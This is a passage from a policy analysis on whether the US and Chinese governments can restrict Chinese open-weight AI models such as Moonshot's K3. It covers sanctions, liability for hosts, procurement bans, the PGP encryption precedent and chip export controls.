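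Prices have also been falling for years. Mozilla estimates that the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 costs about a sixtieth of what it did 45 months earlier. The labs still raised enormous sums during those years, because each new model did things that the cheap ones couldn't. A lab can charge a high price only until free models catch up, so its income depends heavily on how long that takes. Anthropic can probably cope with a lag of four months or more, but Ball's first step would begin to look much more serious if the lag shrank to a few weeks.

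Investment so far shows little sign that free models are starving research of money. Chip shares fell into a bear market around the time of K3's launch, but some analysts soon played down the shock, as Quartz's *A little-known Chinese AI startup shook Wall Street* (2026) reported. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

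Some of those contracts may be older than K3, so they don't prove that investors were unconcerned by its release. They also put Anthropic at risk, because its commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. It can meet them only if sales keep growing fast, so a price war that a smaller or more cautious company could survive might be very dangerous for Anthropic.

It is too early to test the third step. OpenAI's pause in its largest planned training run followed the break-in at Hugging Face and had nothing to do with money. The models the American labs released this autumn ran on chips they had ordered long before K3. If investors did lose confidence in July, progress would probably not slow until 2027 or later.

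## Whether governments can restrict open models

A government cannot recall the copies of K3 that people have already downloaded, but it can put pressure on companies that host the model or sell to the government, and it can restrict the supply of chips. The Chinese government can also put pressure on Moonshot. If enough of these measures work, Ball was wrong to call open-weight models "effectively ungovernable".

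American policy on open models had wavered before K3. In July 2024 President Biden's Commerce Department concluded that there was no need yet to restrict them, according to Fortune (2024). A year later Michael Kratsios publicly opposed export controls on open models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). But in the same year other officials in the Trump administration were working on restrictions for Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four ideas: putting Chinese labs on the Entity List, making American hosts liable for the models, issuing an official warning, and using the Commerce Department's powers over supply chains. Officials who disliked regulation blocked all four. Some of those officials had left by K3's release, and the ideas came back.

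### Blacklisting the developer

American companies need a licence to export to any organisation on the Entity List. Listing the Chinese labs probably wouldn't stop Americans from using their open weights, though Axios wrote that it would "effectively cut off U.S. access". MEXC's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) explains that the list restricts exports of American goods and technology, and an American who downloads K3 isn't exporting anything. A listing would make it harder for Moonshot to buy chips and software, so it would probably delay the next model more than it would reduce the use of K3.

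Sanctions could go further, because the Treasury can forbid Americans from dealing with a company at all. A large cloud company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can sell access to K3, and sanctions would probably prevent one. They would have much less effect on a bank that already has the weights and owes Moonshot nothing.

US restrictions on open models might also run into a legal problem. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Bill Huizenga that would have the government consider punishing companies that copy American models, using either the Commerce Department's blacklist or emergency powers under a 1977 law. That law exempts "informational materials" such as books and films, and judges relied on the exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's orders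 against TikTok. It is unclear whether model weights count as informational materials.

Adding a company to the Entity List also has diplomatic and commercial drawbacks. In June the United States was holding off on listing DeepSeek, and TechRadar expected that a listing would anger the American companies that use DeepSeek's models to save money. By then the government had added nobody to the list since October, the longest gap in over a decade, although a committee had approved some new names. Moonshot therefore had some reason to doubt Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent when he said in July that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table".

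### Making hosts liable

The executive order the White House considered in 2025 would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Most people can't run K3 themselves, so such a rule would affect far more users than a blacklist. It would also be easy to enforce, because hosts advertise their services.

Requiring hosts to guarantee that K3 has no backdoor would in practice be close to a ban. No host can honestly give that guarantee, so Amazon or Microsoft would probably drop the model rather than accept the risk.

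But customers could switch to a host in another country or to Moonshot's own service. An American startup that did so would be sending its data out of the United States, a risk it avoids with an American host. A criminal who switched would no longer be using the one company that might have noticed him. Groups with their own hardware would carry on as before, unless the order also covered private use.

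An order aimed at misuse could instead require hosts to know their customers and watch for attacks whenever they offer a model with strong hacking abilities, wherever the model comes from. That would still miss people who run their own copies, but it wouldn't drive everyone else to hosts abroad.

### A warning or a charge

Ball predicted that the government wouldn't need a ban because it could say that Chinese models might contain backdoors. "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off", he wrote in a passage that Dellinger quotes. A source told Axios in July that officials were discussing a push to highlight possible backdoors.

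A government warning about open models would not be binding, but banks and hospitals have regulators, and their lawyers would ask why they had ignored it. A startup with no regulator might ignore it, and a criminal certainly would. The warning would therefore have the most effect on the companies that are already the most careful. If it were vague, those companies would have no way to satisfy it. A warning that named a flaw, a test for it and the models that failed would be less of a burden to them and give them more information.

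A charge on every token that a Chinese model processes would work like a tariff. There seems to be no public draft of such a charge. In the earlier example of a programming job that takes 100,000 tokens, K3 was $0.33 cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a charge of $3.30 per million tokens would wipe out the difference. If K3 needed twice as much output for the same job, about $1.64 per million tokens would be enough.

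A host could add the charge to its bills, but a bank that runs K3 on its own servers has no bill, so the government would have to trust the bank to count and report its own tokens. The charge would also fall hardest on the cheapest models, which companies use for large numbers of simple jobs. It would do little for safety, because raising a model's price doesn't make it less dangerous. It would mainly protect the income of American labs, at the expense of American customers.

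### What the White House decided

Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". The administration does not seem to have announced such a decision. The best account is a *New York Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. According to the report, Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, spent weeks debating whether to intervene. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American models more competitive.

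"Declined" is a little too strong, since the administration backed off only for now. People in the industry told the *Times* that they expected no hard measures before Xi Jinping's visit in September, so diplomacy may have mattered as well as lobbying. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta argued for open models. OpenAI and Anthropic privately pressed for restrictions on Chinese ones, according to another *Times* report cited in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. That report supports part of Sacks's charge against the two companies. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said he had not been involved in any conversation with the administration about a ban.

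Officials publicly distinguished between copying models and releasing them openly. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes a post in which Kratsios called large-scale covert distillation unacceptable but said that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation. This distinction gave the administration a reason to punish Moonshot without objecting to open weights.

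In early August the White House finished a framework for testing powerful models before their release. It asks American companies to voluntarily submit closed models with leading hacking abilities, and exempts their open models (Ramkumar, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, 2026). Chinese models were never likely to be included. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's good graces, and that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

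On safety grounds, the exemption leaves out the models that most need testing before release, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. The administration may have recognized this. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that by 13 August it was preparing to include powerful open models in the testing. Its policy of promoting American open models did not change. That month, Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that the National Cyber Director hoped other countries would adopt them.

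The government did not act on the Entity List threat for at least the next two months. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government had not listed any Chinese developer of open models over distillation.

### What the government buys

Congress has gone further than the White House, but mainly on the government's own purchases. Rules on these purchases are fairly easy to enforce, because a supplier that lies about its product can lose the contract.

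| Measure | Who would have to stop using the models | Which models | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence act for 2026, section 1532 | The Pentagon | DeepSeek's, and other covered models | Law |
| Senate defence bill for 2027, section 1651 | The Pentagon | Those of ten named Chinese developers, including Moonshot, and models derived from them | Not law in mid-October |
| China FIREWALL Act | All federal agencies | Those of "foreign entities of concern", and software that relies on them | Introduced on 1 October |

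Congress's existing ban may be broader than Emil Michael suggested when he said that Congress had restricted only DeepSeek. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the ban as also covering systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The new section in the Senate's defence bill would remove any doubt that Moonshot is covered. By mid-October that bill had cleared committee and the House had passed its own version, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026).

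Some states moved earlier. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek's app from government devices in early 2025.

These rules leave private companies free to use K3 but could still affect many of them. A software company that sells the same product to the Army and to supermarkets may decide against K3 to avoid maintaining two versions, one with a Chinese model and one without. Zhou expects a similar chilling effect among contractors and in regulated industries. The rules change very little for a company that sells nothing to the government.

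Restrictions on open models could hamper the government's own work, depending on the exceptions. Hugging Face's staff needed a Chinese open model to investigate the July break-in, and a federal agency might one day need one for the same reason. The FIREWALL Act has exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research, which would probably cover such a case if the agency could use them quickly enough.

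### What makes a model Chinese

Each of these measures needs a definition of a Chinese model. In *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad*, Bedor asks whether a model is still Chinese if its maker distilled it from American models, or if an American has fine-tuned it. He doesn't answer the question, but treats it as a reason not to try such measures.

The simplest way to define a restricted model is by the company that developed it. The legal text collected by ETO, which tracks AI legislation, covers models from DeepSeek, its parent company High Flyer, firms in which High Flyer owns at least 20%, and companies on certain government lists. Officials can check ownership and list membership. But a company test would treat a product from Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, as American, even though Anysphere acknowledged basing it on one of Moonshot's open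 models, as PBS reported.

The Senate bill instead covers models whose weights or training outputs derive "substantially" from a restricted model through fine-tuning, distillation, merging or quantization (storing the weights with less precision). This would probably cover Cursor's product, and a supplier couldn't avoid the restriction just by renaming K3.

But "substantially" is hard to measure. Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model by a tiny amount, so an official might call the result entirely new after counting the changed weights, or a copy after measuring the size of the changes. Distilled models are even harder to classify, because they may share no weights with the original. A model that got most of its training examples from K3 could perhaps be called Chinese, but one that got a thousandth of them from K3 hardly could. By the same reasoning, K3 would be partly American if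 Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers.

Officials would also have trouble proving that one model was derived from another. They can compare a fine-tuned model's weights with its parent's, and the two sets will usually be very similar. Distillation leaves no such evidence in the weights. When a supplier offers only a closed service, officials can't see the weights and have to rely on what the supplier tells them.

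Bedor is right that no single definition will work, but defining the models is easier when a law has one clear purpose. If Congress is worried about backdoors, the law should cover fine-tuned copies, since a backdoor can survive fine-tuning, but distilled models are less of a concern. If it is worried about propaganda, it can test a model's answers and ignore which model it was derived from. If it wants to keep money from Moonshot, the law should depend on who gets paid. A model's nationality makes no difference to misuse, since a criminal could use an American model just as well.

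### The encryption precedent

Bedor argues against restrictions mainly by citing the history of PGP, a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released it in 1991. The American government treated strong encryption as a weapon, and when copies of PGP turned up abroad, it investigated him for illegal export. It dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. By then his supporters had published the source code as a book, because the export controls did not cover books.

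Netscape's SSL system protected credit card numbers on the early web. The US government let Netscape export only a weakened version with 40-bit secret keys, while Americans could use 128-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found one in eight days by trying possible values on spare computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same computers would have needed about 3 × 10^26 times as long for a 128-bit key.

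Bedor points out that many Americans also used the weak version because it was easier to get. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers discovered that an attacker could still trick many browsers and websites into falling back on export-grade encryption that nobody had removed.

In 1999, an appeals court ruled that publishing encryption code is protected speech, but it withdrew the opinion to hear the case again. The government loosened its controls in January 2000, and a few months later another appeals court ruled that source code is protected speech. Bedor oversimplifies this history when he says that courts eventually ruled for publication and the government relaxed its controls. Complaints from American software companies that were losing sales abroad probably mattered at least as much as the judges.

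Those rulings may not protect K3 either. The judges protected source code because programmers read it to exchange ideas, and people can't read K3's 2.8 trillion weights that way. Moonshot, as a foreign company operating abroad, has no First Amendment rights. Its American users might, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1965 that Americans have a right to receive communist propaganda by mail.

The comparison with PGP fits best for existing copies, because K3 can't be recalled now any more than PGP could be in 1991. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by Slashdot, also thinks a complete ban on Chinese open models is impossible. As in the 1990s, restrictions on existing copies mostly bind people who obey the law.

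The comparison with PGP is weaker in three other respects. PGP fitted on a floppy disk and ran on any home computer, while K3 would fill more than a million floppy disks and needs at least a dozen data-centre accelerators. Any good programmer could write a new encryption program from published mathematics, but only a few organisations can train a successor to K3. An old copy of PGP could also go on protecting someone's email for years, whereas an old model soon falls behind. A government that can't restrict K3 might therefore still achieve a lot by delaying the next model.

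### Chips and the next model

The United States is now trying to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the AI chips that they can't import. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule that restricts chip sales to data centres in more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, and requires new licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026)). Sellers must find out who really owns and controls their customers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called such renting a loophole that China had exploited "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

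Chinese companies can't easily replace those chips. In Senate testimony, Feith (2026) cited an estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 accelerators in 2026, while American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million, 43 to 111 times as many.

Early signs suggest that the pressure works. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and may not release it until 2027.

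The chip rule can't have caused the first part of that delay, because it took effect only on 19 November. One source blamed better defences against distillation. According to Zhou, Anthropic says its new measures cut by 90 to 99% the amount of Claude's reasoning that a copier can extract. If those measures caused the delay, a private company has so far slowed an open Chinese model more visibly than any law has, without restricting anyone's right to publish weights.

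A longer interval between open releases would increase the lag between open and closed models. K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when its weights came out. If nobody released a better open model for six months, the lag would reach about eight months, and if nobody did for a year, about fourteen. It won't grow that much if DeepSeek, Alibaba or an American company releases a better one sooner. But even a few extra months would give defenders more time.

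The rule can't remove chips already in China, and Alibaba and Huawei have adapted their own chips to run K3. Better designs also reduce the hardware a model needs. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs as well as models with two to three trillion. Stored as compactly as K3, its weights would fit on three H200s instead of twelve. Chip controls can therefore delay access to a given level of ability but can't keep it scarce forever. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* may be too pessimistic about Moonshot, which expects to keep releasing models, though half as often.

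Other countries bear some of the rule's cost. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The hourly price of renting a B300 chip had fallen by 7% since the end of October, to $7.19, perhaps partly because of the rule.

### Governments that can cut off access

Closed models are much easier to restrict, as the American government showed a month before K3 came out. On 12 June, after tense calls with Dario Amodei, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*). The order barred foreign nationals anywhere, including in the United States, from using the company's most advanced models. Amazon had earlier raised concerns with Bessent about the safety of Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*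 (2026). The ban was over by early August.

This episode gives some support to the case for closed models. The government decided that a model was too risky for some users and cut them off within days, which it could not have done with K3. But those users had no say, and a foreign company that had built its product on Claude could lose access to the model over a weekend because of a dispute in Washington.

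Some people took this as a reason to want open models. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), the policy expert Saif Khan predicted that much of the world will "at least on the margin" prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier models. A week after the order, Lambert and Xu warned in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (2026) that if America also restricted open models, other countries would turn to China's. These are forecasts, and there seem to be no figures on how many customers switched. Still, keeping a model that no one can take away is a sensible precaution for a foreign company.

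The Chinese government could make the same kind of decision. Officials in Beijing have reportedly discussed limiting foreigners' access to China's best models. Unlike Washington, Beijing can order Moonshot not to publish the next model's weights before anyone can download them. Such an order would affect every foreign user at once and would be more effective against open Chinese models than anything the White House considered.

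Closing its best models would hurt China. Moonshot relies on foreign hosts for computing power it lacks, and Xi has been telling other countries that they can count on Chinese openness. A narrower limit seems more likely, such as the export controls on malware tools that China proposed in October. If Beijing did close its best models, people in Washington who fear them would be pleased, but American startups that build on them would have to look for an alternative at home. Foreign companies that had already downloaded K3 could keep using it but wouldn't get its successors.
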